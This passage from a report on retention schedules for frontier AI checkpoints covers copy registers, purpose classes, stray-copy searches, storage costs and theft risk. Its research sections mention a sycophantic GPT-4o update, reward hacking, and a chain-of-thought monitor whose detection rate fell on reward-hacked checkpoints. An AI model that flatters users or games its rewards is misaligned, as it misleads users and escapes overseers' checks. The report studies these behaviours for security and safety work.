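The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary baseline for many kinds of AI systems. Sotiropoulos's government-commissioned *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* identifies it as the basis for TS 104 223, a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarizes the code in its entry *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The main demands it lists include protecting and monitoring AI assets and disposing of data securely at the end of its life. According to that summary, the UK code deals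 with destruction more directly than RAND or the EU does. However, the entry is short, still needs a second editor's approval, and mentions neither a number of copies nor a maximum retention period.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines five levels of protection for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. These build on the 2024 levels for weights without replacing them. The researchers consider know-how harder to protect because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads, while a developer can centralize weights on secured servers. To do that, the developer must know where all the copies of the weights are.

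### What the register should contain

The design below combines these measures with ordinary records practice. Each copy has its own entry, and several entries can point to the same checkpoint. The example entry describes an invented copy that a safety team uses for testing.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy number | C-20418 |
| Checkpoint | Run 7, step 95,000, end of pre-training |
| Fingerprint | A short code calculated from the file's contents |
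| Contents | 16-bit weights only, 2 TB |
| Location | Evaluation server 3, site B |
| Made from | Copy C-20377 |
| Class and purpose | Evaluation; tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Owner | Head of evaluations |
| Approved by | Chief information security officer and head of research |
| Trigger and period | 90 days after the test report is final |
| Latest end date | June 30, 2027 |
| Legal hold | None |
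| Last confirmed | December 1, 2026 |
| Outcome | Still held |

The owner field names a role rather than a person because people leave. The latest end date applies if the trigger never occurs, for instance because the team abandons the test report. The "made from" field lets an investigator who finds one bad copy trace the others. The contents field shows whether the copy is a full training state, bare weights or a compressed version.

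The developer should keep the register entry for a copy after the copy is destroyed. The entry's outcome field records who destroyed the file, when and how, which is evidence that the developer followed its retention schedule. If the entry were deleted too, a properly destroyed copy would look the same as one that was never registered.

The register could also help thieves, since it lists every place where the company keeps its most valuable files. It needs strict access controls and should never contain encryption keys. Most researchers need to see only the entries for their own copies.

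### Creating entries automatically

A training run that saves 30 checkpoints a day and writes each one to two places produces 60 copies a day. Staff will not fill in fourteen fields by hand for every save, so the software that makes the copies has to make the entries too.

The team would choose the class, owner and retention period for routine saves once, at the start of a training run, and the storage system would reject any file that lacked them. One standing entry could cover all the brief copies on the training machines' own disks, with a rule that the machines erase them within a set number of hours. Anyone who wanted to keep a routine save for longer would have to move it to another class and give a new purpose and end date.

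The copying tool should create the register entry before it makes the copy. If it crashes between the two steps, the register lists a copy that doesn't exist, which is harmless and easy to find. In the opposite order, a crash would leave a copy that the register doesn't list. For deletion, the system should remove the file, check that it has gone, and only then close the entry.

By default, a new copy's end date should be no later than that of the copy it came from. Otherwise a researcher could keep a checkpoint indefinitely by copying it every few months, even without intending to evade the schedule. A fine-tuned or averaged model needs its own entry and end date, along with a link to its parents so that the developer can trace every model built on an original later found to have a problem.

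### Searching for unregistered copies

Automatic entries cover only copies made with the approved tools. An engineer with direct access to a disk can bypass those tools with a single command, and copies from before the register existed won't be in it. The developer therefore also needs to search for unregistered copies, as at SL2.

The search starts with a list of everywhere weights could be stored, including cloud storage accounts, training machines, research servers, backups and contractors' systems. Software then lists the large files in each place and compares them with the register. Size works as a first filter because few other files are as big as a frontier model. But the threshold has to be well below 2 TB, because a compressed copy may be a quarter of that size and training software often splits a checkpoint into many smaller files.

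The next step is to compare cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that are the same for two identical files and almost certainly different for any others. Hashes find exact copies quickly, but they miss a copy that someone has compressed or converted to another format, because changing even one byte changes the whole hash. To catch these copies, the software can read a sample of the numbers in a suspicious file and compare them with the numbers at the same positions in known checkpoints. Compression shifts each weight only slightly, and light fine-tuning usually does too, so the resemblance should still be obvious.

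Encryption makes this harder because a well-encrypted file looks like random data, so a scanner can't recognize the weights inside without the key. But a scanner with keys to every copy would be an attractive target for attackers, and it would have the direct read access that people aren't allowed under SL3. It would be safer for the storage system to calculate the fingerprints and samples when it first writes each file, so that the scanner can compare those without opening the file. For files that someone encrypted privately, the developer has to rely on file size, access logs and records of large network transfers.

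The comparison should also check that the search found every copy listed in the register. If a copy is missing from the results, someone may have deleted it without recording the deletion, or moved it somewhere the search doesn't reach. The second possibility is worth investigating promptly.

When a search finds an unregistered copy, it is better to lock the file than to delete it immediately, since it may be under a legal hold or be the only surviving copy of something important. The security team should then find out who made it and why, and either register it with an owner and an end date or destroy it. Some of the copies found will be decoys. At SL3, RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server so that an alarm goes off if anyone opens it, although many experts doubt that this works. Most employees aren't supposed to know about the decoys, so the security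 team would need to keep a separate, restricted list of them.

How often a developer should search for stray copies depends on how long it is willing to leave one undetected. With monthly searches, a copy made the day after a search can go unnoticed for almost a month. That may be tolerable for an old research model but too long for the company's most capable one. Searches of the company's own systems will not find copies on a personal hard drive or a thief's server. The EU code's alerts on copying to unmanaged devices are a useful addition because they give the developer a chance to notice such copies as they are being made.

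## Sorting checkpoints by purpose

Every entry in a copy register needs a class based on the reason for keeping the checkpoint. Most checkpoints worth keeping serve one of five purposes: rollback, evaluation, research, legal duty or long-term preservation. No frontier developer appears to have published a schedule built on these classes. The scheme below applies ordinary records practice to model weights.

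Each class has an entry test, the condition a checkpoint must meet to join it. A checkpoint does not qualify for any class just because someone feels it might be useful one day.

| Class | Entry test | Owner | What to save | Who may read it | What ends the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A team would load it to restart a run or replace a faulty live model | Head of training or head of deployment | Full training state for a run; weights alone for a live model | Training and serving software, plus a few engineers | A newer version has proved itself |
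| Evaluation | A named test depends on this exact version | Head of evaluations | Weights alone, in the format tested | The test team, through a restricted interface | The results are final and the time for follow-up tests is over |
| Research | An approved project needs it and no public model would do | Project lead | Weights alone, unless the project resumes training | Named project members | The project ends |
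| Legal | Counsel identifies a law, contract or proceeding that requires it | General counsel | The file as it stood, unaltered | Nobody without counsel's approval | Counsel releases it in writing |
| Archival | Executives decide to preserve a particular model | Head of records | Weights, plus the code and settings needed to run them | Nobody routinely | Nothing automatic; executives review it periodically |

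### Rollback

A training team keeps rollback checkpoints to restart after a crash or return to a point before training went wrong. Both uses require a full training state and may also require old training data. Some systems assemble each batch of data while the model trains, so the team can't replay a stretch of training unless it has saved those batches. *BatchWeave* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage system that decides which batches to delete according to which checkpoints are still in use. In one robotics dataset, preparing the video for training expanded it to between 62 and 9,068 times its original size. A forgotten checkpoint could therefore prevent the deletion of much more data than it contains.

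Rolling back a live model requires only the weights, in the format the servers use. The best-documented case is OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI began rolling out an update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company recognized the problem by Sunday and changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore still needed the old weights four days after the new ones had fully replaced them.

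If OpenAI had deleted the old version as soon as the rollout finished, it could not have rolled back when it discovered the problem. Good test results before launch would not have made deletion safe. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. Developers should therefore keep a checkpoint for rollback until its replacement has been shown to work well in use, not just until launch.

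OpenAI decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process. A developer writing such a test would want to try it on a model known to be sycophantic, which is a reason to move the withdrawn version into the evaluation class instead of deleting it.

### Evaluation

A system card is a developer's public account of how it tested a model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two products with the same weights but different safeguards, the company generally tests several checkpoints from different points in training. It then judges the model's risk from both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it.

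Anthropic got some of its biology and chemistry results from an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without harmlessness safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer can appear less capable than it is. Outside testers may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. At regular intervals, Anthropic also asked intermediate checkpoints the same 41 questions about training and deployment.

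With this many versions, it is easy to lose track of which one produced which result. In the summary of its risk findings, Anthropic attributes all the evaluations to the final snapshot, but two pages later it explains that several scores came from an earlier, helpful-only snapshot. Printing a file fingerprint beside each score would remove the ambiguity, provided the developer still had the file.

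Developers also go back to old models when a test changes. Anthropic recently updated a virology test on which Claude Opus 5 had scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 had scored 0.56. On the new version the order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful, but it needed both older models to measure them. This supports keeping the main tested version of each model for a while after its report appears. It gives less reason to keep every snapshot, since a developer can usually describe a trend from the scores it already has.

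### Research

Most of the evidence on the research value of old checkpoints comes from open projects, because outsiders can see what people did with the files. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes one such project. It publishes intermediate checkpoints and a separate set for each stage after pre-training, as Ai2 does with *Olmo 3*. Users must agree to an acceptable use policy before downloading the models.

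Researchers use collections of checkpoints to study how models develop. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models to test whether models acquire skills in a consistent order. *Coopshift* (2026) examines how training beyond the base model affects cooperation between models. It compares three checkpoints from each of seven model families: the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning, and the version after further training on preferences or rewards.

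Early checkpoints are especially useful for this work. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 checkpoints from Pythia, a family of open models trained for 143,000 steps. Eleven of them come from the first 512 steps, less than 0.4 percent of the run. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models learn to turn their internal calculations into predicted words, uses 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000. A rule that kept only the latest three checkpoints would have deleted nearly all of these.

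Some of the research bears directly on safety, such as work on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task properly. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) follows models through reinforcement learning and identifies a precursor to openly exploiting the score. Across checkpoints, this precursor also correlates with misbehavior outside the original task, so it might serve as an early warning. A developer that kept only the final model could see the reward hacking but not how it began.

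Checkpoints can also be useful to people who did not make them. A team led by Golechha released versions of two open models, OLMo and GPT-OSS, that it had trained to game their rewards. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reuses these checkpoints, which avoided the need to train new ones, to test a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of hidden influence on its answers. For OLMo, the detection rate fell from 75 percent before the reward training to 25 percent at step 1,200. For GPT-OSS, it stayed between 88 and 94 percent. The paper treats these results as illustrative because it uses few checkpoints and small samples.

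When the right checkpoints don't exist, researchers may have to train a model of their own. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) used public checkpoints from BLOOM but found them too far apart for detailed analysis, so it trained a separate model with about 257 million parameters, saving checkpoints at steps that were powers of two and every 5,000 steps. This is affordable for a small model but would be far too expensive for a frontier one. The same problem arises when a model's training recipe is published without its weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) released instructions and results for 48 models but was not cleared to publish their weights, so anyone who wants those models has to train them again.

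An intermediate checkpoint is also a poor substitute for a model fully trained on fewer tokens. *EvoLM* (2025) compares checkpoints taken 20 billion and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run with models trained on only those amounts. The checkpoints did consistently worse on general tasks and mathematical reasoning. Developers normally make smaller weight adjustments towards the planned end of a run, and an intermediate checkpoint has not been through that phase. Researchers who treat one as a finished model will underestimate what a model of that size can do with the same amount of training.

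These studies needed only about 20 to 30 checkpoints from a run, often concentrated near the start. For a trillion-parameter model, 30 checkpoints holding only weights would take up 60 TB, compared with 14,000 TB for a thousand full training states. But the developer has to decide in advance which checkpoints to keep, because the early ones will otherwise be gone by the time someone asks for them.

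The studies also relied on open models, most of them far smaller than a frontier model. A company has little reason to keep a secret checkpoint for research that can be done on a public model. The case for keeping secret research checkpoints is strongest for studying behavior that appears only in the most capable models.

### Legal and archival

The legal class is for checkpoints that a developer would otherwise destroy but has a legal duty to keep. For example, if a user sued over advice from the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, lawyers might need that exact version even though the company had withdrawn it. Counsel should record which duty applies, since nobody can tell from "legal reasons" alone when the purpose has ended. The developer should also leave the file unaltered, because removing the optimizer's data to save space would change the file's fingerprint and could delete something an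 expert wanted to examine.

The archival class should be small because its checkpoints have no automatic deletion date. One set of final weights for each released model is a sensible starting point. The archive also needs the tokenizer (which converts text into tokens), the settings for running the model and the code that defines its architecture. It usually doesn't need the optimizer's data. At the end of a run, the training software described in AMD's *Checkpoint management* saves only the weights by default, which suits an archive but not a team that may want to continue training.

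Anthropic runs all its previous Claude models, including some that predate Claude 1.0, in an internal environment where they can interact with each other. Its commitment to preserve weights does not require it to run them. An archive copy can stay encrypted and offline, but a model that answers requests needs a decrypted copy in memory. A developer that keeps both copies should register the running one separately, with its own purpose and owner, so that it can shut that copy down without touching the archive.

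### Retention settings in training software

Training software already selects which checkpoints to keep, but mostly by counting. Orbax's *ocp.v1.training.preservation_policies module*, part of a checkpointing library for the JAX programming framework, lets a team keep the latest *N* checkpoints, one every *N* steps, the best *N* by a chosen score, those newer than a set age, or those at particular steps. If a team combines these rules, Orbax keeps any checkpoint that at least one of them selects.

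KempnerForge, a training package documented in Kempner Institute's *kempnerforge.config.checkpoint*, keeps the latest three checkpoints by default. It also has an optional window that protects early checkpoints from deletion. With its standard settings, the window covers step 0 and every power of two up to step 512. The study of language acquisition used the same eleven early steps from Pythia, so an automatic rule can serve research well if it is designed with that research in mind.

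Thinking Machines, an AI company, takes a different approach in Tinker, its model-training service. According to its *Manage Checkpoints*, customers can give each checkpoint an expiry time when they save it and change or remove that time later. A checkpoint without an expiry time stays until the customer deletes it. Customers can also attach their own notes, which could include a purpose, but the expiry setting doesn't depend on them.

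These rules can't take purpose into account because their inputs are step numbers, times and scores. If a team saves every 48 minutes, as the Ling Team did, and keeps the latest ten checkpoints, the default in AMD's software, the software deletes each checkpoint after eight hours. One of the biology exercises in Anthropic's system card gave participants 16 hours. Under the latest-ten rule, the software would delete the checkpoint they were testing halfway through the exercise, and the team would lose it unless someone had made a copy.

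Keeping only the best-scoring checkpoint is likely to discard the one with the worst behavior, which a safety team may want when investigating a fault. NVIDIA's *Best Checkpoint Saving* recommends this method for deploying the strongest version and for guarding against a model that gets worse late in training, but advises periodic saves for anyone who needs the full history.

A developer can keep using these tools. It can apply a latest-*K* rule to routine saves and have the software check the register before each deletion, skipping any checkpoint that has another current purpose.

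### How TensorHub protects the last copy

*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with an automatic check of this kind. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, uses it for reinforcement learning, in which some processors generate answers while others use the results to update the weights. The processors generating answers then need the updated weights, typically every few minutes to few tens of minutes. At large scale, this means sending terabytes of weights to thousands of processors.

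TensorHub's central server keeps a list of which machines hold each version of the weights and directs any machine that needs a version to one that has it. The server stores no weights itself. Machines constantly overwrite old versions with new ones, so the last copy of a version could disappear before another machine has fetched it. To prevent this, a machine can specify which versions the system should retain, such as the latest one or the latest few.

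Before a machine overwrites its weights, it must get the server's permission. The server checks whether that machine holds the last copy of a retained version. If it does, the machine first saves the weights to its ordinary memory, and the cluster keeps only that one spare. The system releases the spare once another machine has copied it or a newer version has made it unnecessary. Versions that nobody has marked for retention disappear when the last machine overwrites them.

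The server also doesn't count a copy on a spot instance as the last safe copy. Spot instances are cheap rented machines that the provider can take back at any time, so the copy could vanish without warning.

A retention schedule could use the same mechanism, based on a checkpoint's purpose instead of its position in the sequence. However, TensorHub is designed for short-lived weights. If the last reliable copy of a version fails, the system returns an error and training continues with the next version. Ye and colleagues consider this acceptable because it causes only a brief delay, but losing the only copy of a model used in a safety test would not be acceptable. The server's list isn't a permanent record either, because if the server fails, its replacement starts with an empty list and fills it as the machines publish new weights.

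### Checkpoints that are hard to classify

A checkpoint can have two purposes, as when an evaluation team chooses one that the training team is already keeping for rollback. The register should list both purposes, each with its own owner and end date, and the longest-period rule applies to at least one copy. When the rollback purpose ends, the developer can delete the optimizer's data, since the evaluation needs only the weights, unless a legal duty to keep the checkpoint is still in force.

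Orbax's combined rule also keeps a checkpoint as long as any one reason applies. But it returns only a yes or no for each checkpoint, not which rule selected it, so an engineer who finds the file a year later can't tell whether the reason still applies.

Derivatives need different treatment depending on how much they differ from the original. A compressed or converted version should normally take the class and end date of its parent, unless it has its own purpose. For example, if customers used the 4-bit version of a model, the deployment team needs that version for rollback, and an investigator would want it after an incident. TensorHub's users may compress the weights after every training step, which produces too many versions to classify by hand, so a standing rule has to cover them.

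A fine-tuned version should have to qualify for the archive on its own. If it inherited archival status from its parent, the checkpoints from every experiment based on a released model would be kept permanently. Retention schedules also need to account for exported copies. Tinker lets customers save separate versions for resuming training, generating text and downloading. An expiry time can remove a checkpoint from the service, but it doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

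A checkpoint labeled "withheld for safety" still needs to be sorted by purpose, because the label describes only a release decision. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities, and instead gave a limited set of partners access for defensive cybersecurity. A model used this way is still in service, and the rest of its schedule should start when the last authorized use ends. Other models may never leave the company. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, describes two internal models, one of them intended only for internal use and somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. The retention period for such a model would never begin if it were counted from public release or withdrawal.

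If a developer withheld a model because it was dangerous, that danger is a reason to destroy the model once it is out of use. The developer might still need the model to study the danger or test new safeguards, and can keep a copy in the evaluation class for specific tests. Moving the model to the archive should require approval from executives who have seen the security team's assessment.

A helpful-only version carries a different risk, because a thief would get the model's abilities without having to remove its safeguards. It belongs in the evaluation class and should be kept only for named tests, in as few copies as possible and for the shortest workable period. If the base model and the training recipe survive, the developer can make another helpful-only version for much less than the cost of pre-training. The new version wouldn't be identical, so the developer should keep the original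 until the results that depend on it are final. Outside testers can use the helpful-only version on the developer's servers instead of receiving the file.

### The default class and moves between classes

Every new checkpoint should start in the rollback class, with the shortest retention period the developer uses. Most checkpoints are routine saves, so this default will usually be right. Several tools have the opposite default. Besides Tinker, 2024 versions of Orbax's checkpoint manager and Ray, a framework for running programs across many machines, kept every checkpoint unless the user set a limit. With these defaults, a checkpoint that nobody claims can stay on disk indefinitely.

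Tinkex's *Training Persistence*, a guide to a community toolkit for Tinker, recommends giving throwaway checkpoints a short expiry time and removing it from any that prove worth keeping. A short expiry is a good model for a default class, but removing it is risky for frontier weights because the checkpoint then has no end date.

Anyone who wants to move a checkpoint to another class should ask the owner of that class before the current retention period ends. The owner confirms that the checkpoint passes the class's entry test, then records the new purpose and end date. Only the copies needed for the new purpose should move. If a checkpoint in the rollback class has six copies and the evaluation team needs one, the other five stay in that class and expire on their original dates.

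A legal hold can apply to a checkpoint in any class and doesn't change the checkpoint's other purposes or their end dates. If those purposes end while the hold is still in force, the checkpoint moves to the legal class. When counsel lifts the hold, the developer can destroy the checkpoint unless another duty or purpose still applies.

Checkpoints that predate the schedule can't safely go straight into a class with a retention period of a few days, because their creators may have left and it may be unclear whether a file is the last copy of a released model. The developer can lock these files, list them for every class owner and set a deadline for claims. An owner who claims a file has to show that it passes the entry test. After the deadline, the developer checks the unclaimed files for legal holds and last copies of released models, and destroys the rest.

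## Deciding how long each kind of checkpoint is kept

ISO asks organizations to consider the benefits of disposing of records along with the costs and risks. A developer can apply this advice to checkpoints by keeping each one as long as its expected value exceeds the cost of storing it plus the expected loss from theft.

### The decision rule

For one more month, the rule is to keep the checkpoint if

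*pV* > *s* + *qL*

where *p* is the chance that somebody will need the checkpoint during the month, *V* is what it would cost to manage without it, *s* is the storage bill, *q* is the extra chance of theft that comes from keeping it, and *L* is the harm a theft would do.

*V* depends on what else is kept. A routine save from the middle of a run is worth very little once the team has another from 48 minutes later, since it could restart from either. The exact version used in a published safety test has no substitute, so *V* may be high even if *p* is low.

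Suppose, for illustration, that there is one chance in a thousand that a team will need a checkpoint this month, and that doing without it would cost $1 million. The expected value of keeping it for the month is $1,000. Storing 2 TB of weights costs about $37 a month at a public cloud price, so storage hardly matters. But if a theft would do $1 billion of harm, an extra theft risk of one in a million per month is enough to cancel the benefit. No security team can measure a risk that small, so the rule can't give an exact number of days. It can still show which estimate the decision depends on, which is usually the theft risk for the weights of a capable model.

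The loss *L* has to include harm to people outside the company. RAND's reasons for protecting frontier weights include the security and interests of the broader public as well as the developer's commercial interests. A company that counts only its own lost sales will set *L* too low and keep checkpoints for too long.

Looking at a single month can also mislead, because deletion is permanent. An evaluation team may be very unlikely to need a checkpoint this month but quite likely to need it in six months, when a new version of the test comes out. The developer should therefore add up the benefits and costs of keeping the checkpoint until each possible end date, and keep it for now if the benefits exceed the costs for any of those dates. Doing this for 500 separate files is impractical, but the owner of each class can do it once for a typical checkpoint and again whenever the schedule is reviewed.

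### Events and fixed dates

A fixed date is easy to enforce because software can calculate it when it saves the file, and the date is certain to arrive. A retention period that starts when a particular event happens fits the checkpoint's purpose more closely, but somebody has to notice the event.

The retention period for a rollback checkpoint most naturally starts when a newer checkpoint has proved stable. If training stops for three weeks while engineers trace a hardware fault, a rule that deletes every save after 14 days would leave no rollback checkpoint to restart from. If the 14 days are instead counted from the next stable checkpoint, the last good save survives the pause. The latest-*K* rule also preserves it, since that rule deletes nothing until a new save arrives. The schedule needs to define "stable". For example, a checkpoint could count as stable if it loads correctly and training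 has continued from it for a set number of steps without an unusual jump in error.

Model retirement is a better trigger for checkpoints connected to a product. At release, a developer doesn't know whether a model will serve customers for three months or two years, so a fixed date could arrive while people are still using it. But retirement often happens in stages. The company may close the model to new customers first, then to most existing ones, while a few customers under contract and some internal tools keep using it. The schedule should name one step as the trigger, and the clearest is probably when the last server unloads the weights.

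The end of a study is the least reliable of these events. Research projects fade out, restart when a reviewer asks for another experiment, or pass to a colleague. A fixed period from the date of approval, renewable on request, works better. If the project lead forgets to ask for more time, the checkpoint is deleted rather than stored indefinitely.

Most classes need both an event-based period and the register's latest end date, and the checkpoint expires at whichever comes first. The exceptions are the last restart point of an unfinished run and the last copy of a released model. When one of these reaches its latest end date, its owner should decide what happens to it instead of having it deleted automatically.

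### A worked schedule

Suppose a developer trains a one-trillion-parameter model and saves two copies of each of 500 checkpoints, none of which is under a legal hold. Keeping everything for a year would use 500 × 2 × 365 = 365,000 copy-days of storage. Under a retention schedule, the 480 checkpoints that serve only for rollback are kept for 14 days each. The other 20 go into classes with longer retention periods, with one copy of each.

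Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage in a single region at $0.000027397 per gibibyte-hour, or about two cents per gibibyte per month (a gibibyte is about 7 percent larger than a gigabyte). At that rate, storing a 14 TB full training state costs $8.57 a day, and storing 2 TB of weights alone costs $1.22 a day. The table assumes that rollback copies are full training states and the rest are weights alone.

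| Class | Checkpoints | Copies of each | Days | Copy-days | Storage cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | 480 | 2 | 14 | 13,440 | $115,200 |
| Evaluation | 12 | 1 | 365 | 4,380 | $5,400 |
| Research | 6 | 1 | 180 | 1,080 | $1,300 |
| Archival | 2 | 1 | 365 | 730 | $900 |
| Total under the schedule | 500 | | | 19,630 | $122,800 |
| Everything kept for a year | 500 | 2 | 365 | 365,000 | $3.1 million |

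The schedule cuts copy-days to about 5 percent of the original figure and the storage bill to about 4 percent. Nearly all of the reduction comes from no longer keeping routine saves for a year. Keeping research checkpoints for 120 days instead of 180 would change the total by about 2 percent. The archival row covers only the first year, and the two archival checkpoints will add 730 copy-days every later year until executives decide otherwise.

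A large developer would probably pay less than the list price or run its own disks, although disks are getting more expensive too. Kovar (2026) reported in *NetApp Raises Storage Prices, Keystone Rates By Up To 35 Percent* that NetApp, which sells storage systems, has raised prices on its hard-drive products by up to 40 percent. A 40 percent increase would add about $49,000 to the scheduled bill and $1.25 million to the other.

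A retention schedule can save money without reducing the risk from theft. If the developer kept all 1,000 copies for a year but deleted the optimizer data after 14 days, the bill would fall from $3.1 million to about $550,000. Copy-days would stay at 365,000, and a thief could still run every model.

The developer should also count copy-days until the file can no longer be recovered. Many storage services keep deleted files for a while so customers can restore them, and Google Cloud charges for these "soft-deleted" files just as it does for live ones. If a checkpoint remains recoverable for a week after its 14 days are up, the developer should count 21 days.

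### Why copy-days can mislead

Cutting copy-days by 95 percent usually reduces the risk of theft by much less than 95 percent. Copies in the same store share the same security controls, so a thief who gets past them can take any of the copies.

Suppose a developer keeps its checkpoints in two stores, and each has an independent 1 percent chance per year of a break-in that exposes everything inside. The chance of at least one theft in a given year is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent. This is the same whether the developer keeps 500 checkpoints or 20, provided that each store always holds at least one worth stealing.

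The risk of theft falls when a store becomes empty. If training takes 120 days and the second store holds only rollback copies, the last of these expire on day 134 under the schedule, leaving nothing to steal there for the rest of the year. The chance of theft drops to about 1.4 percent, which is a useful reduction, but one much smaller than 95 percent.

Forgotten copies make a far bigger difference. Suppose staff have left ten copies in ten other places, such as research servers and old test machines, and each has a 5 percent chance of being stolen per year because nobody looks after it. The chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year becomes 1 − 0.99² × 0.95¹⁰, or about 41 percent.

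| Situation over one year | Copy-days | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| Everything kept in two stores | 365,000 | 2.0% |
| Schedule applied, both stores still in use | 19,630 | 2.0% |
| Schedule applied, second store empty after day 134 | 19,630 | 1.4% |
| Everything kept, plus ten forgotten copies | 368,650 | 41% |
| Schedule applied, ten forgotten copies remain | 23,280 | 41% |

The ten forgotten copies add only 1 percent to the copy-days in the fourth row, but they account for nearly all of the risk. A developer that applied its schedule perfectly to the two main stores but never searched elsewhere would have a low copy-day total and still be almost as likely to lose a model as before.

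The percentages are invented, and assuming independence may overstate the benefit of emptying one of the main stores. If a single administrator's password opens both, the chance of theft from them is closer to 1 percent than 2 percent, and emptying one barely reduces it. The comparison between the rows would still hold for a wide range of figures, as long as neglected copies are easier to steal than well-guarded ones. RAND's warning about less secure copies depends on the same assumption.

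This also means the decision rule can mislead when applied to one checkpoint at a time. If a store already holds 499 checkpoints, adding one more barely changes the chance of a break-in, so *q* is close to zero and the rule favors keeping it. The same is true of each of the others, so the developer keeps all 500. If a break-in would cause a $1 billion loss and has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the store's expected loss is $10 million a year, which the developer misses by assessing each checkpoint separately. The developer should therefore apply the rule to the whole store first, to decide whether the value of its contents justifies having the store at all.

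Some deletions from a busy store still reduce the expected loss from theft, because they change what a thief would find. Deleting a helpful-only version, which lacks the usual safeguards, might matter more than deleting 400 very similar routine saves.

Copy-days may also predict how many forgotten copies appear. If staff leave behind one stray for every 36,500 copy-days, keeping everything produces ten strays a year and the schedule produces about one every two years. But strays probably don't arise so evenly. Researchers copy the checkpoints they find interesting, and those are the most likely to qualify for a longer period under the schedule, so cutting routine saves by 95 percent may not cut strays by 95 percent.

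A developer could also track location-days, which are the days each separate place holds at least one checkpoint worth stealing, added up across all places. In the example, the two main stores contribute 730 location-days and the ten forgotten copies contribute 3,650, which correctly identifies the forgotten copies as the bigger problem. The measure still counts a well-guarded store and a neglected server equally, so it works best alongside a note of how well each place is protected. Copy-days remain useful for estimating storage costs and checking that routine deletions are happening.

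### How fast a stolen checkpoint loses value

Stealing a checkpoint would do less harm once an equally good model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it. RAND notes that after a developer makes its own model public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

The time open-weight models take to catch up roughly indicates how long the advantage lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on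 its own index.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimates it at 6-7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The leading open-weight model on this measure is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 in October, between closed models from March and April that scored 157 and 162. The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

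The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post-January 2025 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Its figures are older than the others, but they are a reason to suspect that public tests make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

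These estimates also count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a developer finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after release, a thief who steals it the day it is finished has a five-month advantage.

Under the worked schedule, a rollback checkpoint from late in the run would stay close to its full value for all 14 days. An evaluation checkpoint kept for a year after the model's release would trail the best open-weight model for about nine of those months on Raschka's measure, or for five to six months in cybersecurity. Most of the expected loss therefore falls early in the period. This is a reason to protect new checkpoints more strictly than old ones, and it weakens the case for deleting an evaluation checkpoint after ten months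 instead of twelve, at least if general ability is the only concern.

A schedule shouldn't assume a fixed three-month lag. Among the releases Raschka lists, the lag at launch ranged from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 days for Ergo. It would be safer to tie the schedule to an event, such as an open-weight model matching the checkpoint's dangerous abilities. That event could trigger a review of how strictly the developer guards the checkpoint, but it wouldn't justify deleting a checkpoint that is still useful.

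An older model can also do a lot of damage. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 was months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Criminals can already download it, so stealing a model of the same ability would add little to the danger, but the example shows that an out-of-date model isn't necessarily harmless.

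Three of a checkpoint's dangers may outlast its lead in general ability: missing safeguards, memorized data and help in attacking later models.

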